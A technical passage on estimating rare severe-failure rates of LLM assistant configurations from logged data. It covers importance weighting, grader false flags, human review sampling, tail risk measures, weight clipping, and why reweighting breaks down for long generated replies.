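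Even for tokens that remain, the software may report the wrong probability. In the example, it might report the original 0.6 for a token it drew with probability 0.63. If this 5% error occurred at 200 tokens in a reply, the reported probability of the whole reply would be nearly 30,000 times too low.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several related faults. Converting a response's tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, so the log should keep the original token IDs. The engine may still be running an older version of the model than the operator assumes. Discarding responses because of their outcome, or postponing long ones, also changes which responses the data contains.

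Filtering can be a serious problem when failures are rare. Landesberg and Narayan dropped 39 of 5,000 prompts because they could not obtain valid probabilities for them. That is 0.8% of the prompts, or 40 times A's severe failure rate. If the conversations that break the recording software are also the ones that go badly, a filter that size could remove most of the failures.

Two engines can also assign different probabilities to the same token when they load identical weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a sentence written by Qwen3-8B, an openly available model. After "The problem states", the inference engine generated "that", but the training engine gave its highest probability to a colon and a line break. In tests with a smaller model, the average gap between the engines was small, but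 the largest gaps were close to 1.0 in log-probability, which means the engines' probabilities for a single token differed by a factor of about 2.7.

These gaps come from rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order depends on the software routines and on how many requests the server processes together. The gap disappeared when both engines used the same routines and a fixed order of calculation, but fixing the order slows the system down.

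Numerical precision has a large effect. Li and colleagues measured a per-token log-probability gap below 0.001 when the inference engine used a 16-bit number format, and about 0.02 when it used an 8-bit format, which saves memory and time. Over a long response, the 8-bit gap added up to 8.9, which would make the weight wrong by a factor of about 7,300. Yang and colleagues found average absolute gaps of roughly 0.005 to 0.015 per token in a larger model, but training updates between writing and scoring caused part of that.

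The larger model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which ones. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this makes very large gaps between the engines' probabilities more common. In one trained model, 99.96% of the variance in the ratio of those probabilities came from tokens to which the training engine gave the higher probability. Those tokens would receive too much weight if they appeared in a log.

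The log should store the probability that the engine assigned to each token when it drew it. Yang and colleagues point out that importance weighting requires this probability as the denominator. Using the logged probability can make the weights look noisier, because recomputing it later hides some of the disagreement between engines without removing it. The operator should compute the numerator by scoring the candidate policy on the engine that would serve it to users.

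Treating the logging policy as a candidate is a simple test for all of these faults. Every weight should then be 1, and the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), should equal the number of records. When Landesberg and Narayan tried this with an identical copy of their logging model, the effective sample size was only 26% of the number of records. Their weights were unreliable even for identical policies, and reweighting did worse when the policies differed. An operator who randomises among configurations avoids this problem, because the probability of 1/5 is exact.

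### Why most flags are false

A person cannot read a million conversations, so operators usually have an automatic grader flag the harmful ones. Suppose severe harm occurs in 2 of 10,000 requests, as it does under A. The grader catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million records:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | about 1,000 | about 1,180 |
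| Not flagged | 20 | about 998,800 | about 998,820 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15% of the records the grader flags are harmful. The grader wrongly flags a very small share of harmless records, but there are so many harmless records that these errors make up most of the flags.

False flags also make policies look more alike. In the running example, the log should contain 40 severe failures from A and 80 from B. The grader would flag about 236 of A's records and 272 of B's, so B would look only 15% worse even though its failure rate is double A's. A would even look worse than B, with about 336 flags, if its style of answering caused false flags on 0.15% of its harmless records.

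A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction of 1978, adjusts for these errors without anyone reviewing the flags:

harm rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the figures above, it gives (0.118% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is the correct answer of 0.02%. But the result depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. If the operator believed the false-flag rate was 0.11%, the estimate would fall to about 0.009%, and at 0.12% it would be negative. Testing the grader on 10,000 harmless records would produce about ten false flags, with a standard error of about three. The false-flag rate would therefore be uncertain by about 0.03 percentage points, which is more than the 0.02% harm rate.

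### Reviewing flagged and unflagged records

Human review removes false flags directly. In two-stage labelling, people review every flagged record and a random sample of the others. Each confirmed harm counts as one divided by its record's chance of review. A confirmed harm in a flagged record counts once, because every flagged record is reviewed. If reviewers check 10,000 of the 998,820 unflagged records, each has about a 1% chance of review, so a harm found there counts as about 100. On average, the total equals the true number of harms, provided the reviewers are correct.

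Reviewing all 1,180 flagged records at five minutes each takes about 100 hours and finds 180 harms. Harms in the unflagged records are much harder to count. There are only 20, so a sample of 10,000 unflagged records finds 0.2 on average. Each harm found in the sample adds 100 to the estimated total, so the estimate can't equal the true total of 200. About 82% of the time the sample finds no harms and the operator's estimate is 180, and about 16% of the time it finds one and the estimate is 280.

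The grader may have missed many harms even if reviewers find none in a sample of unflagged records. If they review 10,000 such records and find no harms, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate among unflagged records is about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed harms in the whole log. The grader's catch rate could therefore be anywhere from about 38% to 100%. Reviewers would have to read half a million records to find even ten missed harms on average.

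Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly call 0.1% of harmless records harmful, they will report about ten false harms in the sample. At a weight of 100, these add about 1,000 harms to the estimate, five times the true total. A second reviewer should check every harm found among the unflagged records.

If the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, the operator can sample more heavily just below the flagging threshold. Landesberg and Narayan give a version of their estimator for uneven sampling that uses each record's chance of review. The benefit depends on how the operator divides the reviews. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed harms are among the 20,000 records closest to the threshold, and the operator still reviews 10,000 records in total. A uniform sample gives the estimated total a standard error of about 44. Putting 2,000 reviews near the threshold and 8,000 elsewhere reduces it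 to about 27. Putting 8,000 near the threshold and 2,000 elsewhere raises it to about 50, because each of the five remaining harms, if sampled, would count as almost 500.

A reviewed record's total weight is its importance weight times its review weight. Under the policy "always use A", a record from A has an importance weight of 5, so an unflagged harm found in the uniform sample, where the review weight is 100, would count as 500 harms. In a log of one million records, that one harm would add 0.05 percentage points to A's estimated severe failure rate, when the true rate is 0.02%.

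To help estimate the catch rate, the operator can also run the grader on failures found through complaints or incident reports. If it flags 180 out of 200, its catch rate for such cases is probably between 85% and 93%. But failures that users notice and report may be easier for the grader to flag, so the catch rate for all failures could be lower.

### Auditing a judge on a new policy

A grader that works well on the old assistant may not work on a new one. This matters most in replay, where every loss is the grader's judgement. Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes a test for this problem, called a transport audit.

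The audit applies to the score correction introduced earlier, which uses a small set of trusted grades to convert each score from a cheap model into an expected trusted score. The correction is fitted to the logging policy's responses. It can also use response length, because model judges often give long answers higher scores whatever their quality. Including length raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%.

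For each new policy, the operator then obtains trusted labels for a small sample and averages the difference (trusted score − predicted score). If the average is clearly different from zero, the rule does not hold for that policy. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, the cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano and the trusted grader was GPT-5. Scores ran from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The rule also worked for an identical copy of the logging policy, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers, where the average difference was −0.31, meaning that the rule underestimated the policy's loss by 0.31. The policy still ranked last, because its true score was about 0.48 and the others scored around 0.75,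 but an operator with an absolute limit on loss might have accepted it. When a policy fails the audit, they advise fitting a new rule or not reporting an absolute score for that policy.

In a smaller failure, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code, with an average difference of −0.065. A candidate should therefore not judge its own work unless it has passed an audit.

The rule's estimates also depend on the mix of cases used to fit it. In a separate test on preferences between pairs of answers, one answer won in about 51% of cases. When Landesberg and Narayan fitted the rule on data where that answer won 30% of the time, the estimate was 0.14 too low, and at 70% it was 0.14 too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within 0.007 of the true value on average, but it was less precise than the rule when the proportions matched. An operator who fills a training set with known harms to get enough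 examples creates the same kind of mismatch. Weighting each example by one divided by its chance of selection corrects for this.

A judge can pass the audit and still be wrong about severe failures. Landesberg and Narayan say that their test checks only the mean and can miss errors in subgroups or in the tails. If severe failures occur in 2 of 10,000 requests, an audit of 200 responses contains 0.04 of them on average, and 96% of such audits contain none. A judge could miss all of A's severe failures and report minor failures on 7% of requests instead of 5%. Its estimate of A's mean loss would be correct, at 0.07, but its estimate of CVaR at the worst 1% would be 1 instead of 2.98.

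Calibrated scores are averages, so they also create a problem for tail measures. About 15% of the flagged records in the earlier table have a loss of 100. If the rest have a loss of 0, a perfectly calibrated rule gives every flagged record a loss of about 15, which keeps the mean right but removes the losses of 100. At θ = 0.05, the 180 real harms add about 26,500 to the sum of exponentials behind entropic risk, whereas 1,180 records with a loss of 15 add only about 1,350. For a tail score, the operator should instead calibrate the probability that each record's loss exceeds a given limit. Each flagged record would then have a 15% chance of a loss of 100, which preserves the 180 severe failures.

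## Estimating a candidate's losses from the log

When every record has a probability and a graded loss, the operator can estimate how often a candidate's losses would reach each level, then compute any risk measure from that distribution.

### Weighting the loss distribution

For n records with importance weights wᵢ and losses ℓᵢ, the importance-weighted estimate of the probability that the candidate's loss is at most t is

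F̂(t) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × 1{ℓᵢ ≤ t}

The indicator 1{ℓᵢ ≤ t} equals 1 when the loss is at most t and 0 otherwise. If the logged probabilities are correct and overlap holds, the estimate is right on average at every t. In a single log, however, the weights rarely average exactly 1, so F̂ rarely equals 1 at the largest loss.

This small error greatly distorts estimates in the tail. In the running example, each of A's records has weight 5 under the policy "always use A", and the number of those records typically differs from its average of 200,000 by about 400. The table shows the effect on the estimated severe failure rate, 1 − F̂(1), when exactly 0.02% of A's records are severe failures.

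| Records from A | Estimated severe failure rate | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 199,600 | 0.22% | 22.8 |
| 200,000 | 0.02% | 2.98 |
| 200,400 | −0.18%, raised to 0 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the weights average 0.998, and the calculation treats the missing 0.2% as severe failures. In the last row, F̂ goes above 1. Huang and colleagues cap it at 1, which gives a valid distribution but here removes every severe failure.

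The self-normalised estimate avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the running example, it is the share of A's own records with a loss of at most t, so the number of A records no longer matters. Dividing this way introduces a small bias. With only one record, the weight cancels and the estimate repeats what happened under the logging policy. The bias shrinks as the log grows, and Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) showed in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* that the estimate converges to the true distribution at all loss levels together. Wan and colleagues later gave the first bound on its error for a log of fixed size.

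### Counting exceedances directly

Another solution is to estimate the exceedance probability itself:

Ĝ(t) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × 1{ℓᵢ > t}

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version and showed that it has lower variance where exceedances are rare. For A's severe failures, the standard error is about 0.00003 with Ĝ(1) and 0.002 with 1 − F̂(1). The operator would need about 4,000 times as many records to get the same precision from F̂. This is because Ĝ(1) sums over the 40 or so severe failures, whereas 1 − F̂(1) sums over the nearly 200,000 other records and takes the small shortfall from 1.

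After self-normalisation the two methods give identical answers, because the weighted shares above and below t then add up to 1. An operator can therefore either count exceedances or self-normalise. An unnormalised F̂ is best avoided when the upper tail is rare.

In papers that use rewards, the worst outcomes have the lowest values, so the ordinary cumulative estimate counts them directly. Converting rewards to losses gives the worst outcomes the highest values, so the operator then has to switch to Ĝ.

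Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, measured the difference on RouterBench, a dataset of 36,481 prompts with results from five language models. The candidates were 32 routers, which are rules for choosing the model that answers each prompt. The loss was the cost in dollars, and the aim was to show that a router kept a given share of requests within a budget. In the main comparison, the logging policy picked uniformly among the five models, as in the running example. They drew 300 simulated logs at each of 30 sizes and recorded how large a log each method needed to approve a router 90% of the time. Both methods used the same type of confidence bound with a 5% error rate.

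| Share of requests that must stay within budget | Records needed, counting exceedances | Records needed, unnormalised cumulative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 99% | 8,600 | More than 300,000 |

The choice of estimate also changed which router the operator would have deployed. With 3,640 records and the 95% requirement, counting exceedances led to routers with an average answer quality of 0.607. With the cumulative estimate, the procedure almost never approved a router, so it fell back on a reference router with a quality of about 0.305. A method that accounted for the total weight did as well as counting exceedances.

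Bourigault and Bourigault also analyze a simplified problem in which the safe policy's share of exceedances stays a fixed percentage below the allowed share, u. They prove that the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/u with the full log and 1/u² when only the weighted indicators behind F̂ remain. An operator who has already reduced a log to such summaries can recover the exceedance estimate and its variance if two more totals were kept for each candidate, the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights. Subtracting the part of each total that comes from losses up to t leaves the part above t.

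These results apply to harm only indirectly. Dollar costs are easy to measure, and the rarest exceedances in the experiment occurred on up to 1% of requests, 50 times A's severe failure rate.

### Adding a predictive model

An operator can also train a model to predict the probability g(t; x, a) that the loss exceeds t when the assistant takes action a on request x. The direct method averages these predictions over the candidate's actions to estimate how often the candidate's loss would exceed t. It needs no importance weights and has low variance, but any error in the model's predictions carries over into the estimate.

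The doubly robust estimate starts from those predictions and uses the log to correct them:

Ĝ_DR(t) = (1/n) × Σ { g(t; xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × [1{ℓᵢ > t} − g(t; xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

Here g(t; xᵢ, π) is the model's prediction averaged over the actions the candidate might take on request xᵢ. The bracket is the model's error on the logged action. If the logged probabilities are correct, this correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. If the operator had to estimate those probabilities, the result still converges to the truth as long as either the estimated probabilities or the model's predictions do. The model should be trained on different records from the ones it is applied to. Huang and colleagues split the data in half, used each half to train a model for the other, and averaged the two results.

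The researchers tested the method by turning two classification datasets into decision problems, with the possible labels as actions. The logging policy followed the candidate 10% of the time and otherwise chose uniformly at random. Over 500 runs on PageBlocks, where the model fitted well, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as much data as the weighted estimates to reach the same error. On OptDigits, the model fitted poorly at small sample sizes, and there the doubly robust estimate did worse than the weighted ones. The correction can also make the estimated distribution fall below 0, rise above 1 or change direction, so the researchers force it to be monotone and keep it between 0 and 1.

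For rare failures, the model is likely to improve only slightly on counting exceedances. It can remove the variance that comes from which requests and actions enter the log, but not the variance that comes from randomness in the outcomes. In the earlier example, one language has 1% of traffic and accounts for all of A's severe failures. A model that captured this pattern exactly would reduce the variance of A's estimated severe failure rate by only 1.6%. A model that could identify every request on which A would fail would reduce it by 80%, but an operator with such a model could use it to prevent the failures.

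### OPRA: one distribution for every measure

Off-Policy Risk Assessment (OPRA), the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Estimate the candidate's whole loss distribution, with weights alone or with the doubly robust method.
2. Find an error ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth at every loss level.
3. Compute each risk measure from the estimated distribution, and report it with a margin of L × ε, where L is the measure's Lipschitz constant.

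All the margins hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so an operator can examine the mean, CVaR at several tail fractions and entropic risk without a separate statistical correction for each. The paper's problem-setting section prints the importance weight inverted, but the estimator uses the correct ratio, which is the candidate's probability divided by the logging policy's.

For the capped importance-weighted estimate, Huang and colleagues prove that

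ε = w_max × √(8 × log(4/δ) / n)

where w_max is the largest possible weight. With a weight of 5, a million records and 95% confidence, ε is 0.030. The Lipschitz constant of CVaR at the worst 1% is 10,000, so the margin is ±296 on a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 100. A second version of the bound, which uses the average squared weight, gives ±133.

### Why the general bound is too loose in the tail

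The weights are only part of the problem. Suppose the operator had a million records from the candidate itself, so that no reweighting was necessary. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies to CVaR and quantiles, then gives

ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

At 95% confidence, this is 0.00136, which multiplied by 10,000 gives ±13.6 on CVaR at the worst 1%. A and B differ by only about 2, so distinguishing them this way would take roughly 190 million records from each.

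The band has the same width at every loss level, so it has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest. At the severe end, a band of 0.00136 is nearly seven times A's whole severe failure rate. The Lipschitz constant adds a second worst-case assumption. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) proves the same kind of bound in two steps. It first shows that the error in CVaR is at most the area between the true and estimated distributions, divided by u. It then replaces that area with the largest gap times the full range of losses, as if the estimate were wrong by ε at every level from 0 to 100.

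Counting severe failures distinguishes A from B much better, since the expected counts in the million-record log, 40 for A and 80 for B, are about 3.6 standard errors apart. For either configuration, CVaR at the worst 1% is 1 + 9,900 × the severe failure rate, because minor failures fill the rest of the tail. Multiplying the error margin for the rate by 9,900 therefore gives the margin for CVaR. The table compares 95% margins calculated separately for each measure with margins from a uniform band on the roughly 200,000 records from each configuration.

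| Measure | A | B | Margin from the uniform band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.070 ± 0.006 | 0.060 ± 0.009 | ±0.30 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.98 ± 0.61 | 4.96 ± 0.87 | ±30 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.18 | 1.17 ± 0.24 | ±9 |

The separate margins rely on a normal approximation, which is reasonable with 40 failures but carries no guarantee and becomes unreliable as the counts fall. In a log of 100,000 records, the expected counts are 4 for A and 8 for B, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors. About 15% of such logs would contain at least as many severe failures for A as for B. No estimator can fix this, because the log contains too few failures.

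OPRA's first and third steps are still useful, because the operator can estimate the distribution once and compute every measure from it. But the operator should get the error margins for tail measures from the weighted count of severe outcomes. If the operator chose a policy because it scored best in the same log, the margins also have to account for that choice.

### Universal Off-Policy Evaluation and whole conversations

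Chandak and colleagues independently developed a similar method called Universal Off-Policy Evaluation. It also starts with the weighted distribution, but to build the error band, the operator picks several loss levels, computes a confidence interval at each and divides the permitted error rate among them. Since a cumulative distribution can't decrease, those intervals also limit it between those levels. The band can therefore be narrow in the tail and wide elsewhere.

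The method then finds the distributions within the band that give the highest and lowest values of the measure. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, so it also works for value-at-risk. Even with the uniform band from a million of A's own records, this search bounds A's CVaR at the worst 1% between 1 and 16.4, whereas the Lipschitz margin gives a range of −10.6 to 16.6.

In simulations that included diabetes treatment and online recommendation, Chandak and colleagues found that bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data than bounds on the median. The bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the log, gave much narrower intervals but without guaranteed coverage. It is particularly risky for rare failures because if the log contains no severe failures, none of the resamples will either, and every estimate of the severe failure rate will be zero.

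The same paper allows for changes in traffic. If the future loss distribution differs from the logged one by at most some amount at every level, the operator can widen the band by that amount. Even a small widening can greatly raise the upper limit on tail losses. For example, allowing for a difference of 0.001 would add up to 9.9 to the upper limit on A's CVaR.

Both papers also cover sequences of decisions, such as the turns of a conversation. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the system drew a new configuration at each turn of a ten-turn conversation, the policy "always use A" would match a conversation only if all ten draws were A. The probability of that is about one in 9.8 million, so a log of a million conversations would probably contain no match. Drawing one configuration for the whole conversation instead keeps the weight at 5.

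A model can help with longer sequences by predicting the loss still to come after each step. Huang and colleagues (2022) tested this on two simulated tasks of 200 steps each, walking beside a cliff and managing a patient's glucose. The doubly robust estimates, which combine the model with the weights, were more accurate than those that used weights alone. On the cliff task, counting exceedances also estimated CVaR at the worst 25% far more accurately than the cumulative method did. The guarantee for the doubly robust method is weak, because its error bound contains the largest step weight raised to the power of the number of steps. If the largest weight is 1.1, that factor is about 190 million after 200 steps.

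### Clipping the weights

When a few records have very large weights, the estimate can swing widely from one log to another. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap M with M. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that a high cap adds little bias but leaves a lot of variance, and that the results are sensitive to the cap chosen. Clipping can only reduce a record's contribution to the estimated loss, so its bias always makes the candidate look safer than it is.

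Clipping can cause a very large bias in the tail even when it changes almost nothing else. Suppose a candidate behaves like the old assistant except on 1% of requests. On those requests, the candidate always runs a risky tool that the old assistant ran 1% of the time. Running the tool on these requests causes a severe failure 2% of the time, and there are no other failures. In a million records, the old assistant ran the tool on 100 of these requests, and two of those runs failed.

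| | No clipping | Weights clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each record where the tool ran | 100 | 10 |
| Total weight in the log | 1,000,000 | 991,000 |
| Estimated severe failures per million requests | 200 | 20 |

Clipping removes 0.9% of the total weight but 90% of the estimated severe failures. Dividing by the smaller total barely changes the result, and more data would not correct the underestimate. The unclipped estimate is also unreliable because it depends on two failures.

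This also shows why ordinary methods for choosing the cap are unsuitable here. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the cap that minimises the estimated mean squared error, and bounds the effect of the bias using the share of weights that exceed the cap. In the example, only one record in 10,000 has a weight above the cap, but those records contain every severe failure.

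A cautious operator can treat all the removed weight as if it led to severe failures. In the example, this gives an estimated rate of 0.902%, which is safe but too high to be useful, since the true rate is 0.02%.

Clipping each step of a conversation separately is worse than clipping the final product, because it removes weight before factors above and below 1 can offset each other. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proves that the resulting bias has a lower limit that more data can't reduce. With a cap of 1, no conversation can have a weight above 1, so on average the estimated loss can't exceed the old policy's loss, and the estimate misses all the loss that the candidate adds.

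Clipping may not reduce error if the weights already have a modest upper limit. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested clipping on weights that could not exceed 50 and found a median change in error of zero at every cap. The paper recommends clipping only when weights have no such limit, and warns that clipping can't replace overlap. An operator who randomises uniformly among five configurations has weights of at most 5, and so has no reason to clip.

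### The log-sum-exponential estimator

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, control extreme values with an exponential average instead of a cap. For positive rewards rᵢ, their estimate of a candidate's mean reward is

(1/λ) × log[ (1/n) × Σ exp(λ × wᵢ × rᵢ) ], with λ < 0

Because λ is negative, the exponential of a very large weighted reward is close to zero, so a single extreme record can't dominate the estimate. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary weighted average.

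The first test of the estimator used samples from a heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of 1. With 10,000 samples and λ = −0.1, the mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.838 for a plain average. The estimate was too low by 0.163 on average, and that bias didn't shrink as the number of samples grew from 10 to 10,000. Removing the bias requires moving λ towards zero as the log grows. In a simulated off-policy problem with very heavy tails and 1,000 records, the mean squared error was 0.67, compared with about 134 for both the clipped and self-normalised estimates.

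The formula looks like entropic risk, but it serves a different purpose. To estimate entropic risk from a log, the operator puts the weights outside the exponential and uses a positive parameter:

(1/θ) × log[ Σ wᵢ × exp(θ × ℓᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ], with θ > 0

This version gives severe losses more influence because the operator wants to avoid them, whereas the log-sum-exponential estimator gives extreme values less influence because they make the estimate of a mean unstable. Using that estimator on losses would understate the severe failures the operator is looking for. In the running example, a severe failure of A has a weighted loss of 500, but at λ = −0.1 it contributes only about a fiftieth of what it should.

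| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean loss | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Log-sum-exponential estimate, λ = −0.1 | 0.040 | 0.017 |

The estimate is too low for both configurations, and much further off for B, which has more severe failures. B's loss appears to be less than half of A's, but the real difference is about 14%.

Redefining the reward as 100 minus the loss doesn't help at this setting. Almost every record from A then has a weighted reward of about 500, so the formula treats them all as extreme and gives an estimated mean reward of about 2 instead of 99.93. λ, like θ, has to be chosen to suit the units.

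The estimator is better suited to ordinary benefits, such as user ratings, when a few large weights make the average unstable, because underestimating a benefit is at least cautious. The operator should still estimate severe failures separately, using unshrunk weights.

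## Why reweighting fails for generated text

In the running example, the operator compares five configurations, and no weight exceeds 5. To evaluate a sixth configuration or a new model from the same log, the operator has to treat the whole reply as the action. Its weight can then be very large, and the number of records needed grows exponentially with the reply's length.

### One ratio for every token

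The weight of a reply with T tokens is a product of T ratios:

w(x, a) = ∏ π(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) / π₀(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

If the candidate gives each token in a 500-token reply a probability 2% higher than the logging policy did, the reply's weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. If each probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 1/24,000. Even when readers can hardly tell two models apart, the weights can therefore be so uneven that a handful of replies determine the estimate.

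*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem, known as the curse of the horizon, in language models trained on replies from slightly older versions of themselves. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems from replies up to ten updates old. The effective sample size shrank and then collapsed. The model then moved abruptly away from the version that wrote the replies, and its accuracy fell sharply. This happened even though the researchers had capped each reply's weight at 8, which delayed the collapse longer than any other cap or filter they tried.

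### How many records a candidate needs

The natural logarithm of the weight is a sum over tokens. Its average over the replies that the candidate would write is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K = KL(π‖π₀), measured in nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2015) that reweighting needs about exp(K) records.

Their theorem has two halves. With n = exp(K + t) records, the average absolute error in the estimated mean loss is at most

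‖ℓ‖ × { exp(−t/4) + 2 × √P(log w > K + t/2) }

Here ‖ℓ‖ is the root-mean-square loss under the candidate, and the probability refers to replies that the candidate writes. With only n = exp(K − t) records, the chance that the weights average at least 1 − δ is at most

exp(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ K − t/2) / (1 − δ)

The weights average 1 in expectation, but their average in a log that is too small is usually well below 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights, called self-normalising, does not solve the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a property that the candidate's replies almost never have, and show that the self-normalised estimate of its frequency from such a log is nearly always 100%.

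The result requires independent records and overlap, which top-p truncation prevents. The log weights of the candidate's replies must also stay close to their average, K. This last condition often approximately holds for long replies, because their log weights are sums of many small terms, but it fails when the candidate matches the old assistant on most requests and differs greatly on a few.

The lower limit applies to the hardest quantity to estimate, and some losses are easier to estimate. If the loss depends only on whether the assistant calls a tool, the operator can weight by the probability of that choice and ignore the wording. This is one reason to restrict the actions under study.

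| Divergence per token (nats) | K for 500 tokens | Records needed, exp(K) | Records needed to estimate a 0.02% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 150 | 740,000 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 22,000 | 110 million |
| 0.05 | 25 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

The last column uses a version of the theorem for rare events, where the estimate has to be right in proportion to a small true rate. If the candidate fails with probability p, the number of records needed is about

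(1/p) × exp(average log weight of the replies that fail)

The table assumes that failing replies have the same average log weight as other replies. If the failures come mainly from replies that the old assistant seldom wrote, the operator needs more records than the table shows. For the policy "always use A", the weight is 5 and p is 1/5,000, so the formula gives 25,000 records. A log of that size contains, on average, one severe failure from A.

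These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. If K is 10 and the log weights are roughly normal, the log weights typically vary by about 4.5 in either direction, which corresponds to a factor of about 90 in the number of records.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) proves a lower limit on the number of records needed, without assuming that log weights stay close to their average. For K = 10, it implies that a log with fewer than about 3,250 records fails at least half the time, meaning that either the weights average more than 1.1 or the log's estimate of K is wrong by more than 1 nat. This limit is only a necessary condition, so a larger log can still fail.

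### Conversations with several turns

A conversation's weight contains a ratio for every token the assistant wrote, across all turns. The user's messages add no ratios because, given the same transcript so far, a user's reply is equally likely under either policy, and those probabilities cancel. Five replies of 200 tokens each, at 0.02 nats per token, give K = 20, which requires about 490 million records.

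Although the users' probabilities cancel, their reactions still make the log less useful. Suppose the candidate asks which medicines someone takes, and the user mentions a blood thinner. The rest of the conversation may be about a drug interaction that never came up with the old assistant. The log can represent that conversation only if some logged conversations took the same course. The probabilities don't cancel if users respond to something outside the transcript, such as weeks of good answers that have made them less careful.

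An operator can keep the weights smaller by weighting each reply only by the ratios in its own turn. This estimates how the candidate would do if it took over for one reply in a conversation the old assistant conducted. A candidate that gradually leads users towards dangerous requests could look safe under this method, because the old assistant wrote all the earlier replies.

### A benchmark with five policies

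Landesberg and Narayan tested reweighting on the 4,961 prompts and five policies described earlier. They used the logging policy's replies to estimate each policy's mean score, then compared the resulting ranking with the trusted grader's. The table shows averages over 1,250 runs per method, with varying sample sizes and amounts of trusted grading.

| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Best policy identified |
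|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | 38% | 9% |
| Weighting after stabilising the weights | 47% | 19% |
| Fresh responses with a corrected judge | 94% | 90% |

Guessing would rank 50% of policy pairs correctly and identify the best of the five policies 20% of the time. The 95% intervals from self-normalised weighting contained the true score about 98% of the time, but only because they were so wide. Their typical standard error was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while four of the five policies had true scores near 0.75.

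Combining the weighted log with fresh responses did not help either. The best combined method ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for fresh responses alone. With unstabilised weights, adding the logged data reduced accuracy to about 79%.

| Policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised weights | Logged replies typical of the policy | Increase in standard error |
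|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy of the logging policy | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9 times |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 60.5 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 23.8 times |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 37.6 times |

Changing the system prompt, one of the smallest changes an operator might want to evaluate, reduced the effective sample size from 4,961 records to about 30. For the larger model, the raw weights ranged from about 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10².

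Inaccurate probabilities caused part of the failure, as the 26% result for the identical copy shows. Landesberg and Narayan could not fully separate this cause from the lack of overlap, so they also ran a simulation in which every probability was exact. They compared three sizes of policy change and replies of 25 to 400 tokens. For the two larger changes, the error of reweighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5 as replies got longer, while the error from using fresh responses stayed near 0.01. Reweighting was much more accurate for the smallest change.

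The outcome in that simulation depended only on the first token, so weighting by that token's ratio alone would have kept the error from growing. With real replies, however, an operator rarely knows which part determines the harm.

### Why a healthy effective sample size can mislead

To stabilise the weights, Landesberg and Narayan replaced them with values that rise or fall steadily with the judge's score, and combined several such versions to reduce variance. For the policy with a different system prompt, this raised the effective sample size from 0.6% to 95%. But at 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.22 around their average of 1, so the estimate must stay close to the log's average, whatever the candidate policy is like. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 100% and the estimate would equal the old policy's score.

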